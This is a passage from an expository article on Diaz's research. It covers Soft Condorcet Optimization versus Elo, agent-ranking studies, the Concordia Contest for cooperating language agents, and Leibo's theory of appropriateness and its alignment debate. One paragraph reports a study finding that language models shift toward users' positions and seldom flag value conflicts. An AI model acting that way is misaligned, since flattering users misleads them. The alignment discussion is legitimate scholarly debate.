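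They then simulated noisy tournaments with a known true ranking and removed some of the results. SCO recovered the ranking better than the other methods when at least 59% of the match-ups were missing, but it was not consistently the best with fuller data. Such sparse data are common on leaderboards, where new agents keep arriving and few have been compared with all the others.

The largest test used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a strategy game for seven players, with 52,958 human participants. A typical participant appeared in only about four games. The team fitted ratings to some of the games and used them to predict the finishing order in others. The average Kendall-tau distance, which is the number of pairs of players placed in the wrong order, was 8.34 for Elo and 8.10 or 8.05 for SCO, depending on the version, an improvement of about 3%. Seven players form 21 pairs, so all the methods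 got more than a third of the pairs wrong.

The Diplomacy result is useful because it comes from real games that were not used in the fitting. But it uses the measure that SCO is designed to minimize. Elo is designed to predict probabilities, so a test that scored the predicted probability of each outcome could favour Elo.

### Diaz's notes on Elo

The clearest record of Diaz's own part in this work is his working notes, *A Propos of Soft Condorcet Optimization and The Elo Rating System*, which he wrote because people kept asking how SCO differed from Elo. He shows that the two update rules differ by a single factor. With the step size and temperature set to 1, Elo moves each player's rating by 1 − p and SCO moves it by p(1 − p), where p is again the predicted chance of the result that occurred.

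| Predicted chance of the result | Elo's step | SCO's step |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

Upsets affect Elo ratings more than other results do, but they barely affect SCO ratings. SCO's loss counts reversed pairs, so a pair in the wrong order adds about 1 to the loss whether the ratings are far apart or very far apart. This protects SCO's ratings from flukes, but it also gives an agent with a badly wrong rating little correction, which is one way gradient descent can get stuck.

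The notes also cover each method's limits. Elo ratings stop changing when every player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Diaz concludes that two players with the same totals of wins and losses must get the same rating, which explains the tie in the pentathlon. This is true when every pair meets equally often, as in complete rankings, but not in general. A player who wins half its games against a strong opponent gets a higher Elo rating than one who wins half of the same number of games against a weak opponent.

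For SCO, the stopping condition for each agent i is

Σⱼ mᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ) = 0

where mᵢⱼ is i's wins over j minus its losses to j, and pᵢⱼ is the predicted chance that i beats j. A Condorcet winner has only positive margins, so it can never satisfy this equation, and its rating rises until it reaches the top of the range. The equation thus gives a second route to Theorem 1. Diaz left open why SCO's stopping points should be better than Elo's.

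The same equation shows why stopping early is risky. When all the ratings start equal, p(1 − p) is ¼ for every pair, so the first step depends only on wins minus losses. In the three-agent example, the differences are +4 for A, +2 for C and −6 for B, so A leads at first. C overtakes A only after B has fallen so far behind that further wins over B add little to A's rating.

Diaz makes another, less convincing criticism of Elo in the notes. A matrix in the fitting problem is always singular (it has no inverse), and Diaz suggests that the usual estimation method may therefore be inappropriate. But the matrix is singular even in ordinary cases, because adding the same number to every rating leaves the predictions unchanged. Fixing one player's rating removes that ambiguity as long as the comparisons connect all the players.

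The notes are explicitly unfinished, and Diaz shared them on Bluesky in February 2025 to help people understand Elo's assumptions. In 2023 he and Aurélien Bück-Kaeffer had already released PopRank, a library for rating agents that train as a population. In March 2025 he reposted news that both versions of SCO were available as open source, and that the C++ implementation was about 40 times faster than the Python one.

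In May 2025, the month Diaz defended his thesis, SCO won a best paper award at AAMAS, a major conference on multi-agent systems. Lanctot, Larson and Ian Gemp also presented a tutorial there on evaluating general agents, and Diaz helped prepare the materials. It covered Elo, statistics, game theory and voting methods. Gemp gave the tutorial again that September at a symposium on algorithmic game theory, as announced on the University of Bath's *Tutorial Speaker* page.

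### Later research on ranking agents

Diaz is not an author of the later papers described here, though two of them use SCO directly. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) asked how to rank agents well with as few tests as possible. In each round, an algorithm chooses a task and two agents, receives their scores and updates its ranking. The table gives the average error over 10,000 rounds in finding and ordering the best three of eight agents.

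| Method | Synthetic tasks that mostly agree | Synthetic tasks that agree less | Atari games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCO | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Average score | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |

The simple average did well on synthetic data, where every task used the same scale. It failed badly on 57 Atari games, even after the team rescaled each game's scores. SCO had the lowest Atari error of the 16 methods, about 40% below Elo's. The true ranking of the Atari agents is unknown, so the team measured error against the ranking with the smallest average Kendall-tau distance to the 57 games. SCO is designed to find that ranking, which gives it an advantage. The synthetic results, where Elo did slightly better than SCO, are a fairer comparison.

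Maximal lotteries, the method that the 2023 paper favoured, give each agent a probability instead of a rank. The probabilities are set so that an agent drawn at random does at least as well as any rival on average. A Condorcet winner gets all the probability, and three agents that beat each other in a circle by equal margins get a third each. Using probabilities lets the method always select a Condorcet winner when there is one and still give consistent results when sets of tasks are merged.

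Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries*, found that small changes in who votes can change these lotteries sharply. They divided votes from LMArena, where people compare language models' answers, into four groups by prompt language. The ordinary lottery on the pooled votes put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did noticeably worse with some groups. Their robust version, which maximizes the win rate in the worst group, spread the probability across four models. The criticism applies to SCO too, because a Condorcet winner in the pooled votes can be a poor choice for one group of users. But a lottery over four models is less helpful to someone who needs a single ranking.

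Another line of work removes numerical scores from game theory. Some evaluation methods treat ranking as a game in which one player picks an agent and the other picks a task, but they need scores that are comparable across tasks. In *Nash without Numbers*, Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2026) define an equilibrium for players who can only rank their options. Suppose an opponent plays rock 25% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 45%. Each of the opponent's moves produces a ballot that ranks the possible replies, weighted by how often the opponent plays that move. A voting rule then picks the best reply. Under the Borda rule, which awards points according to place on each ballot, rock wins. Gemp and colleagues apply the idea to Atari agents and to human votes for a group leader.

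By September 2026, researchers were using SCO to evaluate algorithms that an AI system had written. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite the search code of a game-playing program. They compared the resulting algorithms with 15 established ones on more than 400 games. For each game, a method called AlphaRank turned the match results into a ranking. SCO then combined these rankings, treating each one as a ballot.

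On 19 games that the system had not seen during development, the new algorithms had an average SCO rating of 509.4, against 503.2 for PUCT, the standard method they started from. The new algorithms ranked above PUCT in 62% of these games. The rating scale runs from 0 to 1,000, but nearly all the ratings fell between 490 and 512, so a gap of six points covers more of the actual range than the scale suggests. Li and colleagues attribute the narrow range to SCO's loss function and report the percentages alongside the ratings.

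The narrow band of ratings may also mean that the optimization stopped early. The new algorithms ranked above each of the 15 others in more than half of the unseen games, and a Condorcet winner, which beats every rival in a majority of comparisons, would have a rating of 1,000 at the exact minimum of the sigmoid loss. The percentages are therefore a better guide to the size of the lead than the ratings.

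## Work with Joel Leibo on cooperating language agents and appropriate behaviour, 2024–2026

Soft Condorcet Optimization and rival methods rank agents on tests that an evaluator supplies. Diaz's papers with Joel Leibo are about the ability to get along with others, which is hard to test. Leibo is a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind and a visiting professor at King's College London, according to his biography on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. He wants to use theories of cooperation from cultural evolution and institutional economics to make AI safer.

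Apart from the short paper on Milnor-Myerson games, Diaz's papers with Leibo have many authors, and Diaz is not the lead author of any of them. One paper reports a competition in cooperation between language-model agents. The others develop a theory of what makes behaviour appropriate and apply it to AI.

### The Concordia Contest

Concordia is Google DeepMind's open-source library for simulating social situations with language-model agents. Each agent describes in words what it is trying to do. A program called the game master decides what happens, tells each agent what it can observe, and computes the scores. The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024 used the library to test agents from outside teams. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reported the results. Diaz is third of the 18 main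 authors and Leibo is last.

A mixed-motive setting is an interaction in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could find opportunities for mutual gain in such settings when both the situation and the other players were new to it. They therefore described each test scenario G by three separate parts,

G = ⟨E, ρ, m⟩

where E is the social situation with its rules, ρ is the strategy of the background players, and m is the mode. In resident mode, the agent under test controls most of the players and the background strategy controls a minority. Visitor mode reverses the proportions. A resident has to keep cooperation going among copies of itself, even if a few outsiders try to exploit it. A visitor has to work out how everyone else behaves and fit in. The protocol bases the score on the share of players who end up cooperating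 with one another.

In one of the five situations, a strike, workers decide each day whether to strike or work. If enough of them strike, the boss comes under pressure to raise everyone's wages, but anyone who keeps working earns money in the meantime. In an example with invented numbers, five workers earn $10 a day, and the boss will pay them all $15 from tomorrow if at least three strike today. A worker who stays on the job while three others strike earns $10 today and still gets the raise. If two of those three go to work for the same reason, nobody gets the raise and the remaining striker loses a day's pay.

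In resident mode, the tested agent might play four of these workers, alongside one who never strikes. In visitor mode, it might play one worker whose colleagues strike only if others do. The organisers labelled every situation in advance with the abilities they expected it to require.

| Situation | What the players do | Abilities expected to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | Decide whether to strike for higher wages | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation |
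| Reality show | Talk, then play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation, following conventions |
| Choosing a pub | Agree on a pub with friends who have other favourites, when some pubs may be closed | Coordination, persuasion, handling hidden information and social networks |
| Haggling | Negotiate prices between merchants | Negotiation, calculation |
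| Two villages | Form an alliance against raiders and keep to it | Negotiation, persuasion |

Every agent ran on Gemma 2, a small Google language model with 9 billion parameters, so that richer teams could not win by paying for a stronger one. Entrants wrote only the code around the model, which could store memories, do arithmetic or rework what the agent observed before passing it to the model.

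The organisers published practice scenarios but kept the final ones hidden. The final scenarios came from the same five situations but changed the time, place, number of players and background strategies. The contest therefore tested how agents handled new circumstances and partners, but not new kinds of dilemma.

### What the Contest found

The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. The best agents from the first round then played one another (six according to the paper's text, five according to its diagram). Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest and 1 the highest theoretically possible in each scenario. The average agent scored 0.426. The score is not a rate of cooperation, and the maximum may be unreachable when the other players refuse to cooperate. A comparison with the organisers' baseline is easier to interpret. Only five agents did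 clearly better than this baseline, which the organisers called the "rational agent", and most did about as well or worse.

Agents scored lower in scenarios labelled with persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, with each label reducing the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Smith and colleagues took this as a sign that the contest measured the intended abilities. But the evidence for individual abilities is weak, because there were only 14 hidden scenarios and some labels belong to a single situation. Coordination, for example, appears only in the pub situation, so a low score there could have come from anything else that made choosing a pub difficult. A separate analysis found that persuasion was the main ability distinguishing the top agents from the baseline.

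Raw scores were not comparable between scenarios, so the organisers ranked agents mainly by Elo. They also applied three voting methods, including a version of maximal lotteries, and the top three agents were the same under every method. Many lower-ranked agents were barely better than the baseline, and Elo can be unstable when differences are that small.

Several entrants reported that their agents had scored much higher in practice than in the final. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores may therefore reflect overfitting to the practice scenarios rather than a limit on what language models can do. Gemma 2 also sometimes produced irrelevant text. Because the contest used only one model, nobody could separate its weaknesses from those of the entrants' code.

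Stronger models do not necessarily cooperate more. *CoopEval* (2026) tested modern language models against one another in social dilemmas, games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma that set self-interest against cooperation. Under the ordinary rules, every model defected throughout, regardless of its size or whether it was a reasoning model. Cooperation rose when the researchers added mechanisms, rules that can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player, though some worked much better than others. Gemini 3 models did best overall.

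The two tests measure different things. CoopEval gave its models selfish goals, so defecting in the unmodified games showed that they understood the incentives. The Concordia Contest asked agents to look for mutual gains, and many lost track of their goals. The newer results suggest that better reasoning can help agents use good rules but does not replace those rules.

### A theory of appropriateness

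Human societies have many rules about appropriate behaviour, most of them unwritten. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) tried to explain how people follow these rules and what this implies for AI. Diaz is third of the paper's 14 authors. In the paper, appropriateness is the fit between an action and what a community accepts in a given context. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be unacceptable from a customer-service assistant, even if the same model runs both.

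Leibo and his co-authors model a person as if the brain contained a large language model that has absorbed the surrounding culture. A language model continues a text with whatever is likely to come next. In the theory, people act similarly, by completing a pattern made up of their memories and their present situation. In effect, they answer the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" Economists, by contrast, often model a person as comparing the likely results of each option and choosing the best.

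Leibo illustrates this with taste in music. Someone grows up hearing rock at home and goes to rock concerts with friends. When asked what kind of person they are, they sum up these memories as "I am the kind of person who likes rock music". That description becomes part of the context for their next choice, which makes them more likely to put on rock again. The preference comes from experience, whereas most economic models take preferences as given.

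The theory builds its account of social rules from three definitions:

- A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent.
- A sanction is anything that expresses social approval or disapproval, from a smile to a prison sentence.
- A behaviour is a norm if there is a convention, shared widely among strangers, of approving of it or disapproving of its opposite.

Eating popcorn at the cinema is a convention, but nobody minds if a person goes without. Keeping quiet during the film is a norm, because strangers will glare at someone who talks. Norms can be explicit, such as laws, or implicit, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People can enforce implicit norms without being able to state them. Friends and relatives work out their own arrangements, such as taking turns to pay for dinner.

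These definitions do not require a norm to be useful or good. Many norms are arbitrary, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that social approval can keep bad behaviour in place. The theory explains why a norm persists, but judging whether it should persist requires a further argument.

The theory leads its authors to question AI alignment, which usually means making an AI system pursue the goals its user or developer intends. They argue that researchers developed this idea when they expected powerful AI to be a relentless maximizer with no common sense. A standard example was a cleaning robot that had to throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones. It is hard to write a reward that covers every such case. A language model can already distinguish these cases, and its user can simply tell it to behave like a human janitor.

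This argument gives stronger support for the claim that language models know human norms than for the claim that they will follow them. It also relied on the leading systems of 2024 having learned mainly by imitating people. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning, the kind of training that led to the original worry.

### The polychrome quilt

Five of the 14 researchers, including Diaz, worked with Sébastien Krier of Google DeepMind to turn the theory into a shorter and more combative essay, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025). Diaz is fifth of its six authors. The essay appeared on LessWrong in April 2025 and as a paper in May. Its title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a huge quilt out of different pieces rather than to "getting a clearer vision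 of something true and deep". The essay carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of Google DeepMind.

In the paper, Leibo and colleagues challenge what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would end up agreeing on one set of values. They compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Their main example of work that relies on the axiom is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

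Leibo and colleagues would drop the axiom, because many disagreements persist however much people learn or discuss. In their view, societies stay together because courts, legislatures and habits of compromise keep disputes from turning violent, and these work even when people's values differ. The main question for AI safety then becomes "How can we live together?" They propose four design principles:

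1. Contextual grounding gives an AI system information about where it is, who is using it and why. Without this, developers have to make it bland enough for the least forgiving setting.
2. Community customization lets groups shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
3. Continual adaptation means that systems keep learning from approval and disapproval after deployment.
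4. Polycentric governance divides authority over AI among users, app developers, platforms and regulators.

One company could supply a general model with basic safety limits, and other developers could adapt it for particular settings. The first principle conflicts with privacy because useful context is often personal. Leibo and colleagues suggest processing such data on the user's own device, among other safeguards.

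Another risk of the second and third principles is that a system that adapts to each group may just tell each group what it wants to hear. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) reports a small study of two leading models, which readily shifted towards the user's position but seldom pointed out that a question involved a conflict of values. If other models do the same, customization could hide the disagreements that Leibo and colleagues want institutions to manage.

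### Objections and replies

Many readers in the LessWrong discussion liked the essay, but several thought it misdescribed the field it criticised. One argued that few alignment researchers expect everyone to agree on values, and that under coherent extrapolated volition an AI would act only where human values already cohere. Leibo replied that in practice somebody has to decide where they cohere, and will do so from inside one culture, so the result would look like an imposed agreement to people in another.

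That is a good answer about extrapolated volition, but another commenter pointed out that many researchers have the much smaller goal of building an AI that does not kill everyone, which people with very different values can support. Leibo and colleagues do address this goal in the essay. They argue that "prevent human extinction" becomes contentious once someone has to decide which sacrifices are acceptable and who should make them, and that each party will be tempted to leave the effort to others. These are real political problems, but the technical problem of making a powerful AI reliably avoid killing people would remain even if every government agreed on the sacrifices.

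Another reader expected superhuman AI before 2028 and thought a discussion of polite chatbots missed the point. Leibo answered that rudeness is only today's version of inappropriate behaviour, and that the possible harm grows as people give AI more authority. He also conceded that the theory does not imply one of the 2024 paper's forecasts, that AI-only societies are unlikely on Earth.

The harder part of the objection is that norms depend on sanctions, which a sufficiently powerful AI could ignore. Leibo and colleagues reply in the essay that power should be spread among many institutions to stop any person, company or AI system from becoming that powerful. CoopEval offers some support, since selfish models cooperated more under better rules, but they could not escape those rules. The essay calls for feedback systems that get stronger when someone tries to manipulate them, but it doesn't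 show how to build one. Its proposals are therefore most convincing for AI that still depends on human institutions.

Some critics doubted that a patchwork of communities could deal with practices that are simply wrong. One commenter wrote that some things are "moral atrocities full stop" and that he would oppose a community that practised them rather than compromise with it. In the essay, Leibo and colleagues deny that their view is relativism. They say that societies can condemn war crimes and defend fair procedures as practical ways to protect coexistence, without treating those standards as timeless truths. This argument works for atrocities that threaten the peace, but less well for a stable society that quietly oppresses a minority, where the existing norms may be keeping conflict low.

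The last major objection concerned human nature. Leibo had written that social conventions, norms and institutions cause personal values. A reader argued that biology does too, citing fetal alcohol syndrome, which can make people ill-tempered in any culture. Leibo replied that every theory leaves something out, and that the rational-actor model cannot explain this case either. Another commenter noted that hunters can watch animals follow their own norms without feeling any urge to adopt them. People seem to be born ready to care about some norms and not others. An AI does not inherit this readiness, so it might learn all of a community's norms without being inclined to follow them.

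### Rationality as a norm

The latest version of the theory, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March, with Diaz third of 13 authors. It concentrates on human behaviour and extends the argument to reasoning. Leibo and his colleagues suggest that being rational means meeting a community's standards for justifying beliefs and actions. Those standards vary, just as manners differ between cultures. Some academic disciplines, for example, prefer logical argument and others prefer narrative.

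The paper also links the two kinds of norm to two kinds of learning. A person follows an explicit norm by keeping the rule in mind, much as a language model follows an instruction in its prompt. Experience stores implicit norms in long-term memory, much as training changes a model's parameters. This would explain why people usually behave appropriately without thinking but can still change their behaviour when someone reminds them of a rule.

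Leibo and colleagues argue mainly against rational-choice theory, which explains behaviour as the pursuit of the highest expected payoff. This is a marked change from Diaz's doctoral work on Milnor-Myerson games, which also start from payoffs. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect people, but claim that pattern completion can explain the same effects more simply, because the modeller no longer has to invent a number for how much each person values each outcome.

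Whether this theory is simpler depends on what one counts, because it removes a few payoff numbers but adds a language model with billions of parameters and the modeller's choice of memories and prompts. A theory that can reproduce every effect of incentives is also hard to refute. The best test would be a case in which the two theories predict different behaviour. Leibo and colleagues propose the variety of academic standards as such a case, but rational researchers might also use different methods because they study different things.

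Researchers can also test the theory through simulation. A language model first turns a social question, such as how workers act together in a union negotiation, into a set of characters with their own histories. Concordia then simulates their interactions, and the researchers combine the results to see what the group did. They could compare a simulated strike with real ones, though they would need strikes that were not in the model's training data.
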